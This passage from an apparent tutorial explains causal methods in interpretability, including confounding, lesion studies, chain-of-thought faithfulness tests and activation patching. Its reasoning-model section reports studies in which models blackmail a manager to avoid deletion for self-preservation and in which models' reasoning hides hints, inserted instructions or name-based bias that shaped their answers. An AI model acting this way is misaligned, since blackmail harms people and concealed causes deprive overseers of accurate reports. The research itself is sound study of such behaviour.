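The simple comparison can still mislead when the data contain a few exceptions. Suppose that a collection has 500 photographs with cows, 450 on grass and 50 on beaches, and 500 without cows, 450 on beaches and 50 on grass. The classifier assigns the label "cow" to 90.4 per cent of the photographs with cows and 9.6 per cent of those without. The difference is still 0.81, more than twice the cow's effect. The exceptions make it possible to adjust for the background, which gives the correct effect of 0.36. However, the comparison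 on each background then depends on a group of only 50 photographs.

The interaction between two factors is how much the effect of one depends on the other. Here it is (0.96 − 0.60) − (0.40 − 0.04) = 0. If the classifier instead needed both the cow and the grass, the rate might be 0.96 for a cow on grass and 0.04 for everything else. Removing either one would then lower the rate by 0.92, and adding the two effects would count the same 0.92 twice. If either were enough, the rate would be 0.96 everywhere except on the empty beach, and removing only the cow or only the grass would change nothing. In both cases, a researcher who started with a cow on grass and removed one thing at a time would misjudge the classifier unless they also tested the empty beach.

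Whether two factors interact can also depend on the scale. Suppose a rate is 0.01 with neither factor, 0.10 with either one and 0.19 with both. Each factor adds 0.09 whether or not the other is present, so there is no interaction in the rates. But each factor multiplies the odds by 11 when it is alone and by only about 2.1 when the other is present. Researchers who measure logits, which are related to the logarithm of the odds, may therefore find an interaction where those who measure probabilities find none. The cow example has no interaction on either scale, since the cow multiplies the odds by 16 on both backgrounds.

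### Minimal pairs, randomisation and controls

So far we have assumed that the photographs in the four groups differ only in the animal and the background. Real photographs of cows on beaches may also be brighter, or show the cow from further away. A minimal pair avoids this problem because its two inputs differ only in the factor under study. A researcher could make one by cutting a cow out of a photograph of a meadow and pasting it onto sand at the same size and in the same position. If this is done for every cow, each appears on both backgrounds, so differences between cows can't explain a difference in the rates.

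The gardener can't do this, because no plant can both receive and not receive fertiliser over the same summer. The usual substitute is randomisation, which makes the choice of treatment independent of everything else that affects growth and so satisfies condition M3 from the previous section. However, it balances the groups only on average. If two of four plants are in the sun and the gardener feeds two at random, there is a one in three chance that the fed plants are both in the sun or both in the shade. With 40 plants, 20 of them in the sun, the chance that 15 or more of the sunny ones end up in the same group of 20 is only about 0.4 per cent. The gardener could also randomise separately within the sunny and shaded halves of the greenhouse, which would balance the sun exactly.

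Making a minimal pair can introduce an unintended difference. A pasted cow may have an unnaturally sharp outline, and the classifier's output may depend on the outline instead of the sand. To check for this, the researcher could run a negative control, which is a test that should show no effect if the procedure changes only what it is supposed to. For example, they could paste the cow onto another patch of grass. If the rate fell from 0.96 to 0.80, the pasting would have caused a drop of 0.16, so the researcher couldn't attribute the whole drop on the beach to the sand.

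A positive control is a change that should have a large effect, such as replacing the whole photograph with one of a lorry. If the classifier still gave the label "cow" just as often, there would probably be a fault in the experiment, such as a program that kept loading the old file. Without a positive control, we can't tell whether a factor has no effect or the edit never reached the classifier.

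### Concepts that go together in the training data

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, turned this kind of comparison into a measure for image classifiers. The causal concept effect is

CaCE = E[f(image) | do(concept present)] − E[f(image) | do(concept absent)]

where f(image) is the classifier's output and E is the average over images. For the cow above, it is 0.36.

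To test the measure, they generated images of a single bar and trained a classifier to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. The concept was the bar's colour, red or green, and they varied how strongly it correlated with orientation in the data. Because they generated the images, they could change only a bar's colour and record how the classifier's output changed. They compared this change with the plain difference in output between red and green bars, and with TCAV, an existing method that scores a concept's importance using the classifier's internal activations.

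The fourth column below, which is not from the study, shows the plain difference we would expect from a perfect classifier whose output did not depend on colour, if half the bars were horizontal.

| Red among horizontal bars | Red among vertical bars | Effect of recolouring | Expected plain difference if colour had no effect | Actual plain difference | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
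| 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 98% | 2% | 0.47 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.96 |

The plain difference is always within about 0.05 of the value expected if colour had no effect. It mostly reflects how the bars were distributed, so it is very weak evidence about whether the classifier uses colour. TCAV also gave colour a high score in every row, including the one where recolouring had no effect.

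A classifier does not always rely on a strong association in its training data. When 90 per cent of horizontal bars and 10 per cent of vertical bars were red, recolouring still had no effect, given enough training data. Goyal and colleagues also pasted objects into photographs of rooms and other scenes. Classifiers tended not to use the object when the scenes were easy to tell apart. For bathrooms and showers, which look alike, the object's effect was 0.69 when it appeared in 99 per cent of bathrooms and 1 per cent of showers.

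Most concepts are harder to edit than the colour of a bar. For these, Goyal and colleagues trained a generative model to produce pairs of images that differ in one concept. When the model generated both images from scratch, its estimates for the bars were within 0.05 of the true effects. When it started from a real image and generated only the altered version, it estimated an effect of 0.04 where the true effect was 0.39. The generative model is also trained on confounded data, so it may, for instance, add cars when it is supposed to add only bicycles.

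They therefore ran a positive and a negative control on a classifier of coloured digits. Their measure for this task is the change in probability averaged over the ten digits, which can't exceed 0.2 because moving all the probability from one digit to another changes only two of the ten probabilities, each by 1. Changing the digit itself (the positive control) gave 0.152, and changing an irrelevant marker that appeared at random in half the images (the negative control) gave 0.003. Both controls came out as expected, so they give no reason to distrust the estimates, though they don't prove them right.

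The causal concept effect is an average over everything else in the images, so it can hide an interaction. If a classifier responded only to a cow and grass together, the cow's effect would be 0.92 on grass and zero on a beach. If half the images showed grass and half showed a beach, the average would be 0.46, which is not the cow's effect on either background.

### Double dissociation

Psychologists who study brain damage can rarely choose which parts of the brain to change, so they have to infer how the mind is organised from the abilities that patients lose or keep after an injury.

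A patient who can do one task but not another shows a single dissociation. This is weak evidence that the tasks depend on different parts of the brain, because one task may simply be harder. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) compares this to a person with a damaged knee who can walk but not run, though both need the knee. A double dissociation requires a second patient with the opposite pattern. Many researchers have taken it as the best initial evidence for separate modules, parts that each perform a particular function.

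Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, gives an example from reading. The patient PW could read 67 per cent of concrete words but only 13 per cent of abstract ones, while another patient, CAV, could read 36 per cent of concrete words and 55 per cent of abstract ones. A natural inference is that the brain has separate modules for concrete and abstract words.

Bullinaria warns that two opposite deficits can also come from different amounts of damage to a single resource. Suppose mild damage leaves one patient with scores of 60 on one task and 80 on another, and severe damage leaves a second patient with 40 and 10. The two patients have opposite weaknesses, but the one with mild damage is better at both tasks. This explanation is less plausible for PW and CAV, because each did better than the other on one type of word.

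Researchers can test the inference to modules in an artificial network, because they know how they built it and can choose where to damage it. In *Deep dyslexia*, Plaut and Shallice (1993) trained a network to go from a word's spelling to its meaning, and from there to its pronunciation. They used 20 pairs of words, each with one concrete and one abstract word that differ by one letter, such as TART and TACT, to keep the spellings similar across the two types. The network represented meanings with 98 features. Concrete words had 18.2 of these on average, and abstract words had 4.7.

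A direct pathway led from the letters through a layer of intermediate units to the meaning. A separate group of "clean-up" units received the emerging meaning and sent back signals that corrected it. Plaut and Shallice removed connections at random, making 50 lesions for each location and severity, and counted the words the network still read correctly.

| Lesion | Concrete words correct | Abstract words correct |
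|---|---|---|
| 20% of connections from letters to intermediate units | 52.7% | 25.4% |
| 20% of connections from meaning to clean-up units | 78.9% | 78.8% |
| 70% of connections from meaning to clean-up units | 28.4% | 42.7% |

Damage to the direct pathway produced a pattern like PW's, and severe damage to the clean-up connections produced one like CAV's. As with the patients, each kind of damage left the network better at one type of word than the other kind did, so a difference in overall severity can't explain the result.

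But neither location was dedicated to concrete or abstract words. Plaut and Shallice's explanation is that concrete words have many features, so they activate the clean-up units strongly and get more correction from them when the direct pathway is damaged. Abstract words get less help from the clean-up units, so they lose less when those connections are gone. The activations partly support this, since clean-up units ended close to fully on or fully off for concrete words but tended to stay near the middle for abstract ones. However, if abstract words relied more on the direct pathway, their representations before clean-up might be expected to resemble their final meanings more closely than those of concrete words. The representations of concrete words were closer throughout.

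In *Double dissociation without modularity*, Plaut (1995) examined the effects of individual lesions in this network and concluded that a double dissociation does not require separate modules. Malharin and colleagues report that damage to the direct pathway mainly impaired abstract words and damage to the clean-up connections mainly impaired concrete ones, but either location could produce either deficit, depending on which connections the random lesion removed. This is a problem for studies of single patients, since two people with damage to the same place could show opposite deficits.

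Bullinaria replies that the disagreement is largely about the word "module". The two locations contribute differently to the two types of word, so one could call them modules. But whether or not we call them modules, it would be wrong to conclude that one location reads concrete words and the other reads abstract words.

Bullinaria also warns about small networks, in which a single unit can have so much influence that losing it produces a large and arbitrary deficit. To check for this, he compares each connection's contribution to an output unit with that unit's total input. In a simple network with 30 hidden units, many contributions were larger than the total and were cancelled out by others, but very few were larger in a network with 100. In earlier work with Nick Chater, he found that apparent double dissociations turned into single ones as networks became larger and spread the processing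 over more units. This is a reason for caution about Plaut's individual lesions, because the intermediate and clean-up layers had only 10 units each.

Malharin and colleagues tried to reproduce Plaut's result in a simpler network with no intermediate layer. They trained 10 versions, made 10 copies of each, and removed between 10 and 80 per cent of the connections at random. At every level of damage, removing connections between spelling and meaning left some of these 100 simulated patients worse at concrete words and others worse at abstract words. Removing connections within the meaning layer impaired concrete words more in all but a few borderline cases. This partly replicated Plaut's result, but the test was fairly lenient because they counted a difference of any size as a deficit.

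If enough patients have random damage, some will show opposite deficits by chance. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes apparent double dissociations in a single-mechanism network as the two tails of a bell curve. Suppose the difference between patients' scores on two tasks averages zero, with a standard deviation of 10 points. Among 1,000 patients, about 23 will score more than 20 points higher on the first task, and about 23 will score more than 20 points higher on the second. A researcher who reports only the most extreme patient from each end will appear to have found a double dissociation.

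Properties of the items in a task can also be confounded. Bullinaria discusses a network that Virginia Marchman trained to form the past tense of English verbs. After damage, it lost regular verbs more readily than irregular ones, but it had been trained on the irregular verbs up to 15 times as often. To separate the two factors, Bullinaria trained his own network on both regular and irregular items, with some of each type appearing 20 times as often as the others. Both regularity and frequency protected items against damage. Common irregular items survived better than rare regular ones, so frequency explained the apparent advantage of irregular verbs in Marchman's network.

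### Removing transistors from a microprocessor

Even lesioning every part of a system can mislead if each behaviour tested involves many operations. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied methods from neuroscience to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers that engineers understand completely. They removed each of its 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether the processor could still start each of three video games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

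Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect on any game, removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games, and removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped one or two. Some transistors were necessary for only one game, so a researcher might call one the "Donkey Kong transistor" and another the "Space Invaders transistor". Such a pair would form a perfect double dissociation between the two games.

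Jonas and Kording call this conclusion "grossly misleading". The transistors carry out simple functions, such as parts of an addition, that aren't specific to any game. The fact that the processor can't start Donkey Kong without certain transistors doesn't show that they are specialised for Donkey Kong, or that they would be irrelevant to a fourth game. The test also covered only the start of each game, because the simulator was too slow to play for any reasonable length of time. A transistor that isn't needed to start a game might still be needed later on.

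Recording the transistors without removing them was no better a guide to their function. The activity of a few transistors varied strongly with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, but Jonas and Kording knew from the chip's design that the five they presented were not directly related to that brightness.

The lesion experiment is hard to interpret because switching games changes many operations at once, just as switching from a meadow with a cow to an empty beach changes both the animal and the background. Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would be more informative if the processor repeated a single mathematical operation at every step. One could also use a minimal pair of programs, identical except that one adds two numbers where the other compares them. If removing a transistor stopped only the program that adds, the transistor's effect would have to involve something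 the processor does differently for addition and comparison.

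## Whether a model's written reasoning causes its answer

Many language models write out a series of steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Reasoning models are language models trained to do this at length, usually with rewards for correct answers. The steps usually agree with the answer, but as with poor sleep and headaches, more than one causal structure could produce this agreement. The question may cause the reasoning, which then causes the answer. Or the question may cause both separately, in which case correcting a mistake in the reasoning would not change the answer.

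### Four possible structures

Each token a transformer produces can depend on all the tokens before it, so the answer can depend directly on the question as well as on the reasoning. To find out which matters, a researcher can swap the reasoning between two questions, as with the cow and the grass. Suppose a model works out 17 + 25 step by step and answers 42, then works out 17 + 35 and answers 52. The researcher pastes the reasoning for each sum after the other sum and asks for the answer.

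| Structure | 17 + 25 with its own reasoning | 17 + 25 with the other reasoning | 17 + 35 with the other reasoning | 17 + 35 with its own reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain: the question causes the reasoning, which causes the answer | 42 | 52 | 42 | 52 |
| Common cause: the question causes both separately | 42 | 42 | 52 | 52 |
| Both routes operate | 42 | 42 or 52 | 42 or 52 | 52 |
| The answer depends on neither | 42 | 42 | 42 | 42 |

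In ordinary use, each question comes with its own reasoning, so an observer sees only the first and last columns of answers. The first three structures give the same answers in those columns.

### Cutting and corrupting the reasoning

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, kept the question and changed the reasoning. They gave a model with 175 billion weights eight sets of multiple-choice questions and ran four tests:

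- They cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for the answer straight away.
- They put a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there.
- They replaced the reasoning with rows of dots.
- They reworded the beginning of the reasoning and let the model continue.

On one multiple-choice question, the model's answer depended on its written reasoning. In the question, 30 per cent of a population own a television, and 24 per cent of those owners have at least four. The model correctly worked out that 7.2 per cent of the population have at least four. When the researchers changed the 24 to 20 in the reasoning, the model got 6 per cent, which was not among the choices, and picked 4.67 per cent.

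The first two scores below measure how often the answer changed, averaged over the places where the researchers cut the reasoning or inserted a mistake. A score of 0 means the answer never changed.

| Questions | Score for cutting | Score for mistakes | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| Logic exam (LogiQA) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
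| Text completion (HellaSwag) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The algebra results suggest that the written reasoning strongly affects the answer. The results on easy science questions support the common-cause structure, because the model nearly always gave the same answer without reasoning. The gain in accuracy doesn't reliably show whether the reasoning causes the answer. On the logic exam, reasoning often changed the answer but raised accuracy by only one point, presumably because it made some right answers wrong as well as correcting some wrong ones.

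The dots did not improve accuracy, so the benefit of reasoning does not come merely from having more tokens to compute with. Rewording the reasoning made little difference, which is evidence against the exact phrasing carrying hidden information.

An unchanged answer after a mistake is harder to interpret. The model may have ignored the reasoning, or it may have corrected the mistake a sentence later, in which case the reasoning still caused the answer.

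Whether the written reasoning causes the answer also depends on the model. On seven of the eight sets, reasoning changed the answers of a model with 13 billion weights more often than it changed the largest model's. Lanham and colleagues suspected that a more capable model can often settle on an answer without the written steps.

### Keeping the reasoning and changing the prompt

In *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) also ran the opposite experiment. They kept a model's reasoning fixed and added a sentence to the instructions suggesting a wrong answer. In a separate test, they corrupted the reasoning by replacing its numbers with random digits for math problems and negating some of its statements for logic problems. The table shows the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

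| Task | Own reasoning | Corrupted reasoning | Own reasoning and a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition of long numbers | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.23 |
| Word problems (GSM8K) | 0.74 | 0.02 | 0.75 |
| Logic exam (LogiQA) | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.43 |

The word problems fit a chain. Corrupting the reasoning nearly always led to a wrong answer, even though the question was still there, and the suggestion made no difference. Addition fits a common cause, since the answers depended on the prompt and hardly at all on the written steps. About 65 per cent of the incorrect workings for addition came before a correct answer. On the logic exam, both changes had small but statistically significant effects, so the answers seem to depend on both the prompt and the written reasoning.

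Across 24 combinations of a model and a task, Bao and colleagues found 4 chains, 5 common causes, 10 cases of both and 5 of neither, where the answer depended on neither the instructions nor the reasoning. They changed the instructions but never the question, so the answer in those 5 cases may still come straight from the question. If it does, the question is a common cause of the reasoning and the answer.

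Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, extended the experiment to reasoning models. They classified 63 per cent of the pairings of a reasoning model with a task as chains, compared with 30 per cent for ordinary models. The training method seems to matter. Among three Qwen models of the same size, the one trained mainly by rewarding correct answers showed chains on five of six tasks. The other two, which learned by imitating examples, showed chains on three.

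However, a result can count as a chain even if the reasoning has only a modest effect. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, solved 96.2 per cent of a set of maths problems normally and 85.8 per cent after Fu and colleagues corrupted its reasoning steps. They classified this as a chain because the drop was statistically significant and a misleading suggestion had no significant effect. But the model still solved most of the problems, so it must have been able to reach those answers without the original steps.

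DeepSeek-R1 writes a long passage of thinking followed by a shorter explanation. The corrupted steps were in the explanation, so the model may have drawn its answer from the intact thinking. When the researchers corrupted the thinking and kept the explanation, accuracy fell only to 95.6 per cent. This doesn't show that the thinking is unimportant, because keeping the explanation fixed blocks any effect that the thinking has through it, just as holding stress fixed would hide the effect of poor sleep. If either text is enough to produce the answer, researchers have to corrupt both to find out whether the answer depends on the written reasoning.

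### Resampling one sentence

A reasoning model picks each token at random according to its probability, so the same prompt can lead to different reasoning and different answers. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, used this randomness to measure the effect of a single sentence:

1. Keep all the text before the sentence. Let the model write 100 continuations that start with the sentence, and 100 that start with whatever it writes instead.
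2. From the second group, discard continuations whose first sentence means much the same as the original.
3. Compare how often each answer occurs in the two groups.

For the comparison they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is the sum, over all answers, of

P(answer without the sentence) × ln [P(answer without the sentence) / P(answer with the sentence)]

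where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose that with the sentence the model answers "19" 80 per cent of the time and "20" otherwise, and that without it the shares are 30 and 70 per cent. The divergence is 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.2), or about 0.58. It would be 0 if the sentence made no difference.

The earlier text is the same in every case and only chance determines the next sentence, so sampling tokens randomizes the sentence just as the coin flip randomized the position of the barometer's needle.

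In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasoned that each base-16 digit takes four binary digits, which suggests 5 × 4 = 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 0110 in binary and its leading zero doesn't count. In its thirteenth sentence, the model set out to convert the number to decimal first, and continuations from that point were much more likely to reach the right answer.

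Stopping the model after each sentence and making it answer, as Lanham and colleagues did, would have missed this, because a plan to convert the number contains no answer but leads to the calculations that produce one. Across the 20 pieces of reasoning in the study, calculations had the largest effects on immediate answers, while plans and sentences in which the model reconsidered mattered more when the researchers used resampling. Many of the calculations would have followed from the earlier text anyway. These results come from one model with 14 billion weights and ten maths problems, which the researchers chose because the model solved them only some of the time.

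Resampling can also underestimate a sentence's effect if the model writes the same idea later. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) dealt with this by resampling again whenever the idea reappeared, until it no longer did. The paper applied this method to a fictional scenario in which an AI email assistant learns that a manager is about to delete it and that he is having an affair. Some reasoning models blackmail him, and their reasoning includes sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations".

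Sentences about self-preservation had little measured effect on the blackmail, although they could be read as the reason for it. They disappeared after one to four attempts, and without them the divergence was only about 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that set out a plan had more effect. Macar and colleagues don't regard this as proof that self-preservation plays no part, because a motive could affect the model's activations without depending on these sentences.

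### Text the model would not have written

If a researcher writes a sentence by hand and inserts it, the model may respond to its oddness instead of its meaning, just as a classifier may respond to the outline of a pasted cow. The random digits of Bao and colleagues are open to the same objection. (Setting activations to unusual values raises a similar problem inside a network.)

*Thought Branches* tested how much the source of an inserted sentence matters. The researchers took reasoning that was heading towards blackmail and inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns and similar ideas. These sentences were handwritten, or taken from other models or from the same model in another context. The researchers also resampled from the same point until the model itself wrote a sentence with the intended meaning. The inserted sentences changed the rate of blackmail very little on average,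 while the resampled ones had larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail entirely. A researcher who used only handwritten sentences might have concluded that this part of the reasoning hardly mattered.

Handwritten text can also have a large effect. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three reasoning models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century. Einstein appeared in over 99 per cent of these. The researchers then began the model's reasoning with a sentence saying it should avoid Einstein, for either a mild reason or an absurd one, such as hatred of humans. Across 50 such requests, the expected item appeared in only 7 to 44 per cent of lists, depending on the model and the reason.

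The two results may differ because the instruction to leave out Einstein is simple and comes at the start of an easy task, while a sentence of doubt in the middle of a long plan is easy for the model to override.

Resampling largely avoids the problem of unnatural text, since the model writes the sentence itself in that context. But it cannot test a sentence that the model would hardly ever write there. A resampled sentence may also differ from the original in several ways. If it expresses doubt and also mentions a different plan, the effect may come from the plan. Resampling also takes a lot of compute. The reasoning in *Thought Anchors* averages 144 sentences, so sampling 100 continuations at each sentence means 14,400 continuations for a single piece of reasoning of that length.

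### Causes that the reasoning leaves out

Even if the reasoning causes the answer, it may not mention the answer's other causes. Researchers often use "faithfulness" to mean both that the reasoning causes the answer and that it reports the other causes, but testing each requires a different experiment. To test whether the reasoning reports a cause, a researcher can add one to the prompt, such as a note that a professor thinks the answer is B. If the answer changes to B and the reasoning doesn't mention the professor, the reasoning has left out a cause.

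Anthropic's study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) used six kinds of hint. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that when a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. In their own test, described in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hint 59 per cent of the time, against 7 per cent for a DeepSeek model not trained in reasoning.

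Young then tried the six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions. The rate of acknowledgement ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the thinking texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. Young interprets this gap as suppression, though a final answer may also omit the hint because it summarises the reasoning. These rates are approximate, since three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

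When a model's answers vary from run to run, written reasoning that doesn't mention a hint may still be accurate. Suppose a hint raises the share of runs that end in B from 20 to 60 per cent, and never turns a run away from B. Then a third of the hinted runs that end in B would have done so without the hint, so the hint didn't change their answer.

A hint that the reasoning doesn't mention can still affect the answer through the reasoning. Macar and colleagues took 40 questions on which a hint made a model more likely to choose a particular wrong answer. For each, they picked a piece of reasoning that reached this answer without mentioning the hint. They pasted its opening sentences after the same question without the hint, and let the model continue 100 times. The more sentences they pasted, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. This supports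 the explanation that the hint biases many small steps in the reasoning, which lead to the answer. The evidence that the hint introduces this bias comes from comparing runs with and without it. The transplant alone doesn't prove this, because reasoning that leads to an answer tends to produce that answer wherever it is pasted.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) studies the same cases but instead keeps the hint and replaces the reasoning with three dots. If the model still gives the hinted answer, the hint can work directly. If the answer changes, the reasoning contributed to the original answer, even though it never mentioned the hint.

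Models can also fail to report a cause that is in their own reasoning. After inserting the sentences about Einstein and the other items, Hao and colleagues asked the models why they had left the item out. When the inserted reason was absurd, the models acknowledged it in 1 to 18 per cent of cases and usually gave an unrelated explanation. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged mild reasons in 35 per cent of cases. But the researchers seem to have asked the question after every run, including the 44 per cent in which DeepSeek-R1 had kept the item. If all its acknowledgements came from runs in which it had left the item out, it acknowledged the reason in about 63 per cent of those runs.

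Planted hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that models also leave their biases out of their reasoning when answering naturally worded questions. Macar and colleagues studied a model deciding whether to interview a job applicant. They kept the CV the same and changed only the name, to suggest either a Black woman or a white man. Reasoning in such tasks almost never mentions ethnicity or gender. But the name affected which points the model raised, such as whether the applicant was overqualified, and on average these points accounted for an estimated 77.5 per cent of the name's effect on the decision. A person reading one piece of reasoning would see no sign of the name's influence, but comparing many pieces could reveal it. The estimate comes from a regression on recorded reasoning, so it may be too high if something earlier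 in the text affected both the points and the decision.

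## Patching one component of a network

A name on a CV can affect a model's decision without appearing in its written reasoning, but only by changing the model's activations. To find out which activations carry such an effect, researchers use activation patching, which means copying an activation from one run of the network into another and measuring how the output changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists several other names for the method, including causal tracing, interchange intervention and resample ablation, though some researchers use these only for particular versions.

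### The procedure

Suppose we want to know how a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris".

1. Choose a behaviour and a metric. The behaviour here is answering "Paris", and the metric could be the logit difference, which is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome".
2. Find a matched prompt that leads to a different answer, such as "The Colosseum is in". The first prompt is the clean one and the second is the corrupted one. They should have the same number of tokens, so that each position in one corresponds to a position in the other.
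3. Run the model on both prompts, store the activations and record the metric.
4. Run the model on one of the prompts again, but overwrite one component's activation with the stored activation from the other prompt. Let the model compute everything downstream as usual.
5. Measure how far the metric has moved.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for every component of interest, and the whole procedure for many pairs of prompts.

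The fourth step can go in either direction. Denoising copies a clean activation into the corrupted run to see whether this restores "Paris". Noising copies a corrupted activation into the clean run to see whether this removes "Paris".

Researchers usually report denoising as a normalised score:

score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the logit difference is 3.0 in the clean run, −1.0 in the corrupted run and 2.0 in the patched run. The score is (2.0 + 1.0) / (3.0 + 1.0) = 0.75, so the patch closes three quarters of the gap. A patch with no effect scores 0 and a complete restoration scores 1, but scores can fall outside this range. They also become unstable when the clean and corrupted runs give similar results. If the gap is only 0.1, a patch that moves the metric by 0.3 scores 3. With many pairs of runs, it is therefore safer to average the effects and the gaps separately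 before dividing.

Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with large pieces, such as the residual stream at one layer and position, then moving on to single heads, MLP layers and neurons where patching the large pieces has an effect. Two quick controls test the code. Copying the whole residual stream at one layer, at every position, should give a score of 1, because later layers take no other input. Overwriting an activation with its own value from the same run should change nothing. If either control fails, the code probably has a bug.

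### Four runs and what they measure

Causal mediation analysis measures how much of a cause's effect passes through a mediator. In a network, the cause is the change from a clean prompt a to a corrupted prompt a′, and the mediator is a component M. Y(a) is the metric on the clean prompt, and M(a′) is the component's activation on the corrupted prompt. Y(a, M(a′)) is then the metric when the model runs on the clean prompt but M's activation is replaced with the one from the corrupted prompt.

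| | Rest of the network on the clean prompt | Rest of the network on the corrupted prompt |
|---|---|---|
| M has its clean activation | Y(a), the clean run | Y(a′, M(a)), denoising |
| M has its corrupted activation | Y(a, M(a′)), noising | Y(a′), the corrupted run |

This is the same crossed design as in the photographs of cows and beaches. In ordinary use, an observer sees only two of the four combinations, the clean and corrupted runs. We can observe the other two in a network just by running the model again, but medical researchers can't observe them in any single patient, because nobody can take a drug while one part of their body responds as if they hadn't.

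*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) defines the following effects using these runs. The numbers continue the example above, with an added noised run that has a logit difference of 2.5.

- The total effect of changing the prompt: TE = Y(a) − Y(a′) = 3.0 + 1.0 = 4.0.
- The natural indirect effect, which noising measures: NIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)) = 3.0 − 2.5 = 0.5.
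- The pure indirect effect, which denoising measures: PIE = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′) = 2.0 + 1.0 = 3.0.
- The pure direct effect, which is the effect of changing the prompt for everything except M: PDE = Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′) = 2.5 + 1.0 = 3.5.
- The interaction: INT = Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′) = 3.0 − 2.0 − 2.5 − 1.0 = −2.5.

Rearranging the last formula gives INT = NIE − PIE, which is how much M's contribution depends on which prompt the rest of the network runs on. The total effect is PIE + PDE + INT, which here is 3.0 + 3.5 − 2.5 = 4.0.

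In this example, restoring M brings back 75 per cent of the total effect, while corrupting M removes only 12.5 per cent of it. Both figures are correct, but a researcher who ran only one of these experiments would get a misleading idea of M's importance.

Two logic gates show how much the figures can differ. Let B be everything that bypasses M, and suppose M and B are both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one.

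| Output | Clean | Denoised | Noised | Corrupted | PIE | NIE | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M or B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| M and B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Average of M and B | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

If M and B feed an OR gate, noising M has no effect because B is enough by itself. If they feed an AND gate, denoising M has no effect because B is still corrupted. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts such methods for non-experts, gives the rule that if denoising leaves the output unchanged, the relevant information was encoded elsewhere. The AND gate is a counterexample because M holds half of the relevant information.

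Denoising can also make a component near the output look more important than the ones before it. In an invented example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, restoring the head alone does not bring back "Prize", but restoring the neuron alone does, because the neuron's clean activation already includes the head's contribution. Noising finds both the head and the neuron.

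The names of these effects vary between authors. Pearl's 2001 definition holds the rest of the system at its baseline, so his "natural indirect effect" is the quantity that denoising measures. Vaidvanathan and colleagues follow a later convention that calls this quantity the "pure indirect effect" and uses "natural" for what noising measures. A reader can tell which effect is meant by checking which prompt the rest of the network was running on.

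### When the two directions disagree

Large disagreements occur in real networks. Many studies use the sentence "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", which a model should complete with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification. Kevin Wang and colleagues identified 26 of the 144 attention heads in the language model GPT-2 small as the circuit that performs this task. Some of these heads detect the repeated name, and others, called name movers, copy a name into the answer.

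Vaidvanathan and colleagues patched all 144 heads on 1,000 pairs of prompts. Each corrupted prompt had three unrelated names, none repeated. One name mover had the largest PIE of any head, 2.575, but only the twelfth-largest NIE, 0.294. Its interaction was −2.281, so it behaved much like one input of an OR gate. Other heads can partly take over from the name movers. The heads that help to detect the repeated name behaved more like inputs to an AND gate. Their PIE was close to zero because the corrupted prompts contain no repeated name, but all nine ranked in the top 26 under noising.

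The size of the interaction depends on how far the two prompts are apart. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that

INT = δM · H · δB

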